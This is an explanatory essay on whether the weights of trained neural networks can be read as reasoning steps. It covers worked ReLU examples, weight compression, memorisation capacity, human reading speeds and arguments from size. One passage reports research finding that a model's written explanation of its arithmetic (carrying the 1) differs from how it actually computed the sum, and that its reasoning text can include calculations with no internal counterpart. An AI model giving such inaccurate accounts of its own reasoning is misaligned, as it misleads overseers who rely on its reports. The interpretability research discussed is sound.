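# Reading the weights of trained neural networks as reasoning steps: what size and structure allow

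## What a network's weights are and what reading them would mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. It turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. A toy network has a handful of weights, and the largest language models may have trillions. A training program, not a person, sets their values by making repeated small corrections based on examples. The finished network uses the values the weights have when training stops.

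Anyone who has a network's file can print its full list of weights. Working out what the network computes internally is a separate problem, studied in a research field called mechanistic interpretability. According to the research note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an ambitious hope of the field is to read a network "the way we read a computer program". A person would go through the weights, find an ordered set of steps, and judge whether each step is a sound way of doing its part of the task.

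### Layers, weights and activations

A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds its own constant, the bias. Training sets both the weights and the biases. The neuron then applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, a layer with weight matrix W and biases c turns its input x into ReLU(Wx + c). Without the non-linear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

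The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and the activations are the numbers the neurons produce during it. The activations change with the input, but the weights stay the same.

Training usually begins from random weights. The program runs the network on examples and measures the error with a single number, the loss. It calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process. People choose the architecture, which is the number of layers and neurons and how they connect. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, describe an architecture with p parameters as defining a p-dimensional space in which every point is one network that computes one function. Training moves from point to point through this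 space, and the developers keep the final point.

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to these numbers. Besides ordinary neurons, a transformer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's in proportions that depend on the text. Olah (2023) points out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the shared stream also creates implicit connections between distant layers. Some of the connections a reader would want to see are therefore not stored in the file as single numbers.

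### A network of nine weights

Some networks are small enough to read in full. One of them finds the larger of two numbers, a and b. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives the two identities that it needs: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The second looks like a detour, but the output neuron receives only what the hidden neurons pass on, and a single rectifier would wipe out b whenever b was negative. So two neurons share the job of carrying it. Together the identities give

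max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b),

which is a network with three hidden neurons and, since all the biases are zero, nine weights to look at.

| Hidden neuron | Weight from a | Weight from b | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With a = 5 and b = 3, neuron 1 computes 5 − 3 = 2. Neuron 2 gives 3. Neuron 3 computes −3, which the rectifier turns into 0. The output is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5.

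The same nine numbers, as steps:

1. Work out by how much a exceeds b, and write 0 if it does not.
2. Take b.
3. Add the two.

If a is larger, the sum is b + (a − b), which is a. Otherwise, it is b + 0, which is b. Anyone who can subtract can check this and agree that it is a sensible way to find a maximum. They can also predict the network's output for pairs of numbers it has never been given.

We can now move neuron 3 to the top of the list. We can then multiply the incoming weights of the neuron that compares a with b by 10, and its outgoing weight by 0.1.

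| Hidden neuron | Weight from a | Weight from b | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the same input, this network's hidden neurons give 0, 20 and 3, and its output is 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. It agrees with the first network on every other input too, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, and multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so ReLU(10t) = 10 ReLU(t).

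The 10 and −10 in the second table do exactly what the 1 and −1 did in the first, so their larger size does not make them more important. Weights with the same value can also have different roles. The first table contains −1 three times: one subtracts b from a, one flips the sign of b so that a rectifier can handle negative values of b, and one subtracts a result from the total. A weight has meaning only in relation to the neurons it connects and the other weights around it.

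The number of ways to reorder a network's neurons without changing its function grows very fast with size. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, count d! equivalent orderings for a hidden layer of d neurons, or about 7 × 10^70 for a network with two hidden layers of 32. Each hidden ReLU neuron also has a scale that can be set to any positive value without changing the function. They prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only regular transformations that apply to every setting of the weights and always preserve a ReLU network's function. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, report the same freedom to reorder in image networks and in the attention layers of transformers.

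This is a smaller problem than it sounds for someone who wants the procedure, because the three steps above describe both tables equally well. A reader can also remove the freedom of scale by a convention, such as rescaling every neuron until its largest incoming weight has size 1. Swapping a and b throughout gives ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), which is also the maximum, but no reordering or rescaling of the first network leads to this one. (The theorem allows that, since it concerns transformations that work for all weights, not coincidences between particular networks.) The new network also follows different steps, starting from a and adding whatever b has in excess. So two networks can agree on every input and still reach the answer by different steps. A reader can tell these two apart by looking at their weights, but not by testing them from outside.

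### Activations and written reasoning

Much of what people call looking inside a model is reading activations. For the pair (5, 3), the first maximum network has the activations 2, 3 and 0, which record what happened on that input. But someone who watched the network only on positive numbers would see neuron 3 give zero every time, and might well conclude that it was dead and remove it. The network would then answer 0 for the pair (−4, −1) instead of the correct −1. The weights show that neuron 3 handles negative values of b.

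In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) bases the main argument for studying weights on a comparison with computer code. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input values, so nobody can check a large network's behaviour case by case. Programmers have the same problem and solve it by reading the code, which describes a program's behaviour on all inputs in a manageable length. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour, if people can find a way to understand them.

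Many language models write out a chain of reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. This text looks far easier to read than the weights or activations, but it is not a printout of either. The model produces it one token per forward pass, like any other text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a clear example of how a model's explanation can differ from its computation. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

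The written steps sometimes match the internal ones. When the problem called for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal features for the intermediate step in the text. For the cosine of a large number, the text included a calculation, but the researchers found no internal evidence of one.

The written reasoning also affects what the model does next, because every token already written becomes input to the next forward pass. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps matter by restarting a model many times from each point in its own reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks that there might be a mistake looked equally important, but one changed nothing while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language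 models that judged the steps from their wording did better than a simple baseline, but well below the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Readers can therefore only partly tell from written reasoning which of its steps matter, and the text leaves open whether anyone can read the weights that produced it.

### The comparison with a compiled program

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, a long sequence of machine instructions that usually lacks the original names and comments. Reverse engineers try to work out what the program does from the binary. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares studying a neural network to reverse engineering, with the weights corresponding to the compiled instructions. Olah adds that the architecture corresponds to the processor that runs the instructions, the activations to the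 contents of memory, and a neuron, or some combination of neurons that represents one property of the input, to a variable.

The comparison explains well why single weights are hard to interpret. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. Reverse engineers therefore spend much of their time naming places in memory, and Voss and colleagues do the equivalent for InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For a given neuron, they generate the picture that activates it most and use that as a provisional name. With these names, the weights between hidden layers start to make sense. For example, one neuron that responds to cars draws on window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and wheel detectors in the lower part.

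It also gives some idea of how much work is involved. Olah thinks reverse engineering an interesting network is possible, but guesses that it is harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He adds that he does not know much about reverse engineering ordinary software.

The comparison is weaker on the most important point, because a binary is compiled from source code, while for a trained network "there was never anything like source code in the middle", as Olah puts it. Training goes straight from an objective to the weights. Someone who takes a binary apart knows that a programmer could once read some version of it, but someone studying a trained network can't assume that a readable version ever existed, because the training program lowers the loss whether or not the result has steps.

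Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that two good game-playing networks written by language models from a plan used only 4% and 6% of their weights. A network trained in the usual way used nearly all of its weights, which had a median size of 0.08. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights first and say they do not know how much the many small ones matter.

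Large weights can mislead as well. In the one-layer transformer of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection can only make predictions worse. It seems to be a by-product of forcing many connections through a narrow channel, and a compiler would be unlikely to produce anything like it. Neurons are also hard to treat as variables, since many respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because the network stores more features than it has neurons. The comparison with compiled programs is therefore a good source of methods, but rather poor evidence that they will succeed on any given network.

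Size is only part of the difficulty, as networks that find the maximum of six numbers illustrate. A person would compare the numbers in pairs, then compare the winners. A ReLU network that does the same takes three hidden layers. The network that Myrisiotis describes takes two, with 17 and 41 neurons and up to 840 weights. It doubles the sum of six pairwise maxima, adds 21 absolute values, subtracts 18 others, and divides the total by 12, which leaves the largest number. A computer search found this formula. A patient reader can verify it by hand but would still struggle to say which part of finding a maximum any one of the 39 absolute values performs. A far bigger network, by contrast, might consist of a few plain steps repeated a million times. Whether a network has too many weights to read is therefore a separate question from whether those weights contain a procedure to be read.

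## How much information weights hold and how fast a person can read

The size of a network can mean the size of its file, the size of the shortest file that would behave the same way, or the amount of training data its weights retain. These can differ greatly. For example, a large untrained network whose weights came from a random number generator may fill a terabyte of disk, but the generator's program and starting number, a few lines of text, are enough to recreate it exactly. The network retains no training data.

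The three sizes are much closer together for trained networks, and researchers have estimated each one. They can give only upper limits for the shortest equivalent file, because no program can find the shortest description of every file.

### Files of trillions of weights

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) up to then. In October, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

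A bit has two possible values, so b bits can distinguish 2^b values. Developers have commonly stored each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Willison (2026) put the Kimi K3 download at 1.56 terabytes, which is only about 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion weights. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the weights are in a 4-bit format, and the developers took the rounding into account during training. The remaining half bit per weight presumably stores scale factors shared by groups of weights, and parts of the model kept at higher precision.

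Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router picks 16 of 896 blocks of neurons for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are used to process that token. Someone tracing a single token would have 27 times fewer weights to examine. But the next token may go to other blocks, so a description of the whole network has to cover all the weights.

### How far a file can shrink

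Lossless compression, the strictest kind, recovers the original numbers bit for bit. Whether it can shrink a file depends on how the file stores numbers. In the common 16-bit format BF16, a weight of 0.078125 is stored as +1.25 × 2^−4, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (−4) and 7 for the mantissa (1.25). Most weights in a trained network are small and of similar size, so a few exponents occur repeatedly. In the three language models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined most closely, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights.

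Weights take less space if common values get shorter codes than rare ones. The average length under the best possible code is the entropy, −Σ p log2 p, where p is the share of each value. For the exponents, the entropy was between 2.57 and 2.74 bits instead of 8. The other fields can barely be compressed, because Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralZip*, measured about 6.97 bits of entropy in the 7-bit mantissa and nearly 1 in the sign. An exact copy therefore needs roughly 10.6 bits per weight, about a third less than the original 16. Bravo and colleagues also looked for patterns among neighbouring weights, and found that coding the exponents in groups of four saved between 0.016 and 0.429 bits per exponent.

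A comparison in *LCT* (2026) suggests that this third is not structure that training put there. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 have an entropy of 10.46 bits, 2.55 of them in the exponent. In the largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, a trained language model, the exponents had 2.58 to 2.70 bits. So a compressor of this kind does about as well on noise as on a trained network. This doesn't show that the weights are noise, because such compressors look at only one value or a few neighbours at a time. They would also miss that a few lines of code generated the untrained network. Whatever order training creates must be in how the weights fit together, since it hardly shows in how often each value occurs.

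Much smaller files are possible if the network only has to behave nearly the same as the original. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) set two standards for how closely the rounded model must match the original. Under the weaker one, it must keep at least 99% of the original's average benchmark score. Under the stricter one, it must give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. To measure this, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible token and add these up. The total is 1 if the models agree completely, and they require an average of about 0.99.

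Their program gave each layer between 2 and 8 bits per weight, depending on how much damage rounding did there. Four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters kept their benchmark scores at averages of 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, but needed 5.0 to 6.6 bits to keep their probabilities. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, needed 3.59 bits for its scores and 6.55 for its probabilities.

The gap matters to anyone who hopes to read the smaller file in place of the original. On a set of school mathematics problems, the version of Qwen3-8B that met only the weaker standard generated 2.2% more reasoning text than the original, while the version that met the stricter standard generated no more. Even so, when the researchers fed the stricter version text from the original model, its top-ranked next token differed at 1.9% of positions, mostly in synonyms and punctuation.

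Rounding to about 4 bits also works on larger models. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the language model A.X K2 needs at least 646 GB of memory at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits, and the 4-bit version keeps 99.0% of the average score on eleven tests. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model with 375 billion parameters lost nothing on average over three benchmarks with 4-bit weights, as long as its activations stayed at 8 or 16 bits. Small models in the same family lost more. Under one common 4-bit scheme, the model with 3.7 billion parameters lost 6.9 points and the one with 0.9 billion lost 5.3.

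Removing the freedom to reorder hidden neurons, which Han and colleagues class as redundancy, would save very little space. A compressor could put the neurons in a standard order instead of storing the order that training produced. A layer of 4,096 hidden neurons with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 2,048 weights per neuron, or about 8.4 million in total. Its neurons can be arranged in 4,096! orders, so specifying one order takes log2(4096!) bits, or about 43,000. Using a standard order therefore saves about 0.005 bits per weight. Some activation functions also leave each neuron's scale free, and fixing that scale saves at most one number in 2,048.

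### How much of the training data the weights retain

A file of weights can preserve a network's behaviour without showing how much of that behaviour came from particular examples. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured that share by training transformers on random tokens. Real text has grammar and recurring facts, so a model may predict a sentence well without having been trained on it. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only if it has memorized them.

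The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 80,000 and 20 million parameters. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since log2(2048) = 11, a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the sequences with the model's help, using short codes for tokens that it predicted confidently. If a model cuts a sequence from 704 bits to 100, it has memorised 604 bits of it. Summed over a dataset of N sequences:

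memorised bits = 704 × N − (code length of the dataset, given the model)

Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at a point that depended on the model's size. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to knowing about 36,000 sequences perfectly. Across the models, the plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used almost none of the added precision as memory.

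The figure is a lower bound, since better training might store more, and it describes the capacity of weights rather than how much a working language model actually stores. On ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they were nearly at capacity. With more data than that, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

For an earlier experiment that counted facts, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose the details at random from fixed lists, so the information in each biography is easy to calculate. There were 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0), and the employer determined the place of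 work. The total is about 47 bits per person, excluding the name and pronoun.

The models stored about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter when each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each had appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about one imaginary person take up the capacity of 23 weights, although nothing suggests that any particular 23 weights contain them. The researchers estimated that a well-trained model of 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

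The number of bits per parameter varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a test like that of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. The highest figure reported for a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 2.00 bits per adapter weight, though the adapter's real capacity may be higher. An estimate of a few bits per weight therefore seems safe, but the more precise figure of 3.6 applies to one kind of model learning one kind of data.

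Rounding affects stored facts more than benchmark scores suggest. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models to 8 bits per weight, no knowledge was lost. At 4 bits, capacity dropped from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, although large language models score nearly as well on benchmarks at that precision. Their models were full of facts that all had to be preserved, whereas an ordinary model may have room to spare, and a benchmark tests only a little of what the model has stored. Newer rounding methods are also better. Whatever the reasons for the difference, an unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence that a rounded model has kept all its facts.

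### How fast people take in information

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of silent reading in English. Adults averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, and most people read non-fiction at 175 to 300. These rates are for prose in a language the reader knows well, and people read a page of decimals more slowly.

To compare words with weights, we need to know how much information English carries. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) had people guess a text letter by letter. They were often right, so he estimated that each character carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits, compared with 4.7 bits for a letter picked at random from 26. At one bit per character and six characters per word, counting the space, a person reading 238 words a minute takes in about 24 bits a second.

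Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, got a lower figure from what people do. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and playing fast video games gave results of the same order. They compare this with about a billion bits a second from the senses.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate counts deliberate choices but leaves out the constant, largely unconscious control of the body, which handles far more information. This is a serious objection to treating 10 bits per second as a limit on the brain. It matters less here because working through a list of weights is deliberate, and nobody has shown that the unconscious processes that keep us balanced can help with it.

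People also keep only a small part of what they read. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates from memory experiments that people add about 2 bits a second to long-term memory, and that an adult has accumulated roughly a billion bits. A trillion weights at 3.6 bits each could hold about 3,600 times as much.

Working memory, which holds the items a person is using at the moment, is even more limited. Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* popularized a limit of seven items. *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (Cowan, 2001) lowered it to about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. By comparison, Kimi K3 has a hidden dimension of 7,168, so a neuron that takes input from its full width adds up 7,168 products.

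Readers can store on paper or a computer what they cannot hold in memory, and grouping items also helps a great deal. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed players a board for five seconds. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game because he saw familiar formations, but he did little better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random. Just as a familiar formation lets a player treat half a dozen pieces as one unit, a name such as "wheel detector" can let a reader treat a few thousand weights as one unit, if those weights form a pattern someone can recognise.

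### Reading times for a trillion weights and for ten thousand

A person reading one weight a second without sleeping would need 10^12 seconds, or about 31,700 years, to read a trillion weights, and 88,700 years to read Kimi K3's. That pace leaves time to look at a number such as 0.078 but not to do anything with it.

This way of counting charges the reader for digits that may not matter. A more generous sum uses the capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, and supposes that someone has recoded that content as English at one bit per character:

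1. 10^12 weights × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or as many characters.
2. At six characters per word, that is 600 billion words.
3. At 238 words a minute, it takes 2.5 billion minutes, or about 4,800 years.

With eight hours of reading a day it would be 14,400 years, and at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, without a break, 11,400. The result also changes in proportion to the number of bits that the reader has to take in for each weight:

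| What the text has to contain | Bits per weight | Years of non-stop reading for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a BF16 file | 16 | 21,300 |
| The same file after lossless compression | about 10.6 | 14,100 |
| Enough to keep the next-token probabilities | 5.0–6.6 | 6,700–8,800 |
| Enough to keep the benchmark scores | 3.3–4.7 | 4,400–6,300 |
| Memorised random tokens, at capacity | 3.6 | 4,800 |
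| Facts about imaginary people, at capacity | 2 | 2,700 |

The least certain number in this calculation is the 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest models in that experiment had 20 million parameters, and a trillion is 50,000 times more. A test on a larger model gives the estimate some indirect support. Morris and colleagues used it to predict how well an outsider could tell whether a given text had been in a model's training data. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, two of three predictions were within a percentage point, and the third was off by about four points. A trillion-parameter model is still more than 600 times larger than that. If the true figure for the largest models is 0.8 bits per parameter, the reading time falls to about 1,100 years.

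The recoding is also artificial. A program can turn any string of bits into fluent English by using the bits to select among likely next words, but the resulting sentences wouldn't describe the network. The 4,800 years is therefore only the time it takes to get through that volume of content once, with no allowance for understanding it. Whether this makes large networks unreadable depends on whether a reader needs all of the content.

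Reading a network of 10,000 weights at one weight a second takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. At 3.6 bits each, the weights hold 36,000 bits, though this is again an extrapolation, since the smallest model that Morris and colleagues measured had 80,000 parameters. That is as much information as 6,000 words of English, which an average reader finishes in 25 minutes. Time is no obstacle at this size, but working memory still is. If the 10,000 weights form a single layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, each neuron adds up 100 products, and a person can keep about four of them in mind.

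## The argument that size rules out direct reading

The reading times in the previous section make it tempting to conclude that nobody could ever understand a large network from its weights. That conclusion needs two more premises. In full, the argument is:

1. The weights hold far more than a person can take in.
2. No much shorter description keeps what matters about the network.
3. The network does not divide into parts that a person could understand separately.
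4. So no person can understand the network by reading it.

The argument needs the second premise because, if the weights had a shorter description, a person could read that instead. It needs the third because a reader could otherwise study the parts one at a time or divide them among colleagues. The first premise is safe to assume for the largest models. The other two are true of some of what networks learn but perhaps not of the rest, so size alone doesn't settle whether direct reading is possible.

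### Working through a whole model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict sense of understanding a model, called simulatability, which requires that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition leave room for only a few orders of magnitude of disagreement. Kimi K3 is not simulatable, because it uses 104 billion weights for each token, and a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,300 years to produce a single token.

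Like neural networks, large decision trees can fail this test, although people often recommend trees because they are easy to follow. A decision tree sorts cases using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. If each case passes through 20 questions, the tree can contain more than a million different ones (2^20 − 1). Following one case takes 20 steps, while reading the whole tree at one question a second takes 12 days. Lipton therefore suggests separating the total size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. He also argues that deep trees, unwieldy lists of rules and linear models with very many inputs can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, so their readability depends more on that limit than on the tree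 structure.

Being able to do the arithmetic is also not enough for understanding, as the network that finds the largest of six numbers illustrates.

Newer research often uses "simulatability" to mean how well someone can predict a model's outputs after reading an explanation of the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts what the model would do if the input were different. A model with any number of weights can meet this standard, as long as the explanation is short enough to read.

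### Whether a shorter description exists

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* from the contrast between the code that trains an object-recognition network, which can take fewer than 100 lines, and the trained network, which has millions of weights. They say that they and their students understand the code, but that nobody they know feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

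Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge how good a position is, and a rough count of the plausible games, assuming 800 moves with 100 possibilities each, gives 10^1600. They think the rules of good play have a long tail, meaning that however many a player has learned, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this long tail of rules.

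Much everyday knowledge also doesn't follow from general principles, so a network has to store it. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Lillicrap and Kording add that researchers could not readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand the smaller networks either.

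The two examples support the second premise to different degrees. Facts about balloons are hard to compress, but each one is easy to understand, and the only difficulty is their number. A judgement about a Go position is harder to break into separate items, but the lack of a known short description of good Go play doesn't prove that there is none. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, but they set a demanding standard for it. People should be able to use it to write a strong Go network directly, without training one.

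Training code usually cannot serve as a short description of a network's weights, because it omits the data, which supply most of the information in them. AlphaGo Zero is one exception. DeepMind trained it entirely on games that it played against itself, so its weights follow from the rules of Go, the training program and the random numbers used during training, provided that the hardware repeats every calculation exactly. The second premise, that the weights have no much shorter description, is therefore literally false for this network. But the short description is useless to a reader, because the only way to get a judgement about a Go position from it is to run the training again. The premise should instead be that there is no much shorter description that a person could *use*.

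Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, make a similar distinction. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, but could not then have predicted the position of Venus. Even a real insight can produce a short description that is awkward to use. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other basic connectives from a single one, written ↑, which means "not both". This shortens the list of symbols, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements become almost unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann therefore count both the length of the description and the length of what people must write to apply it.

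People keep their explanations compact partly because they have to teach and defend them. Training networks for accurate prediction involves no such pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann also expect it to produce what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. Their argument is about what is likely, so particular networks could still turn out to be simple.

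Hendrycks and Hiscott make the argument from size most directly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and people want an explanation that fits in short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the model's behaviour to a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, that might suggest the model never needed to be so large.

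This last step is wrong because a short account of how a network looks up facts would not make the stored facts unnecessary. One paragraph can explain how a telephone directory is arranged and how to find a number in it, but the directory itself can't be shortened to a paragraph. A kilobyte is also a very low limit, since readers don't have to rely on short-term memory alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. That is evidence against a few simple rules, but not against a long and orderly set of them.

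Their point about unusual cases is stronger. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the situations in which it does something dangerous. A summary that leaves out these cases may be accurate nearly all the time and still miss what a safety researcher most wants to know.

### Answering one question at a time

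An encyclopedia's length doesn't stop people from using it, because they can find the article they need without reading the rest. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* suggests a similar requirement for descriptions of networks. It first objects to the idea that understanding is the same as compression, since a ZIP file of a network's weights is smaller than the original but doesn't help anyone understand the network. The post suggests that a good description should also let a reader answer a question about one part of the network by looking at a small part of the description, without unpacking the rest.

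The idea comes from coding theory. A locally decodable code stores a message in a longer form, from which a program can recover any single bit by looking at only a few of the stored bits, even if some of them are wrong. The Hadamard code is a simple example. To store the three bits 1, 0, 1:

1. List all eight ways of selecting some, all or none of the three positions.
2. For each selection, write 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number.
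3. To recover the second bit, choose a selection that leaves out position 2, such as positions 1 and 3. Its entry is 0, because it contains two ones.
4. Look up the same selection with position 2 added. Its entry is also 0. Adding the second bit changed nothing, so that bit is 0.

There are four such pairs of entries, so a program that picks a pair at random will usually get the right answer even if an entry is damaged. However, a message of n bits needs 2^n entries, which is about 10^30 for 100 bits, and according to the post, the length of every code that needs only two look-ups must grow exponentially. The post suggests that this might reflect a deeper limit on understanding, a conflict between keeping a description short and making it easy to consult.

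That seems doubtful, because the extra length is there to protect against errors. A program can look up any weight directly in an undamaged file. One commenter also points out that ZIP-type compression programs are fairly easy to adapt for local access. Retrieving a single weight therefore takes little computation, but people want to know what the network does, and they can rarely learn that from one weight.

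Another comment illustrates this with the four weights 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785. A ZIP program treats them as a string of digits, but a reader who knows that the network uses them as a two-by-two matrix can replace all four with "rotate by 54 degrees", which is shorter and easier to use. (The comment mistakenly gives the angle as 36 degrees.) A third commenter asks why the parts of an explanation should match the parts of the file at all.

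Local access also works better for some questions than for others. The answer to "How does the network add two-digit numbers?" might be in one part of the network. But "Is there any input that would make it reveal a password?" concerns the whole network, and a reader can answer "no" only after a person or program has checked everything that could matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise the same difficulty about unusual cases.

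For the more limited questions, the network could be readable even if the second premise is true. Its full description could be enormous, as long as the parts made sense separately. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

### Long proofs and large programs

Mathematicians have already dealt with a proof that is too long for almost anyone to master, that of the theorem classifying the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which doing one after another gives a transformation in the same collection and each can be undone. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

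They could work on it separately because a mathematician can use a theorem without knowing its proof. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group in which the order of the transformations matters has an even number of elements. Such a group must then contain a transformation that undoes itself when repeated, and much of the later work starts from there. Someone continuing that work needs Feit and Thompson's result but not their argument. There is also a shorter account of the whole classification, a 350-page book that a 2015 article in Scientific American describes as its "CliffsNotes."

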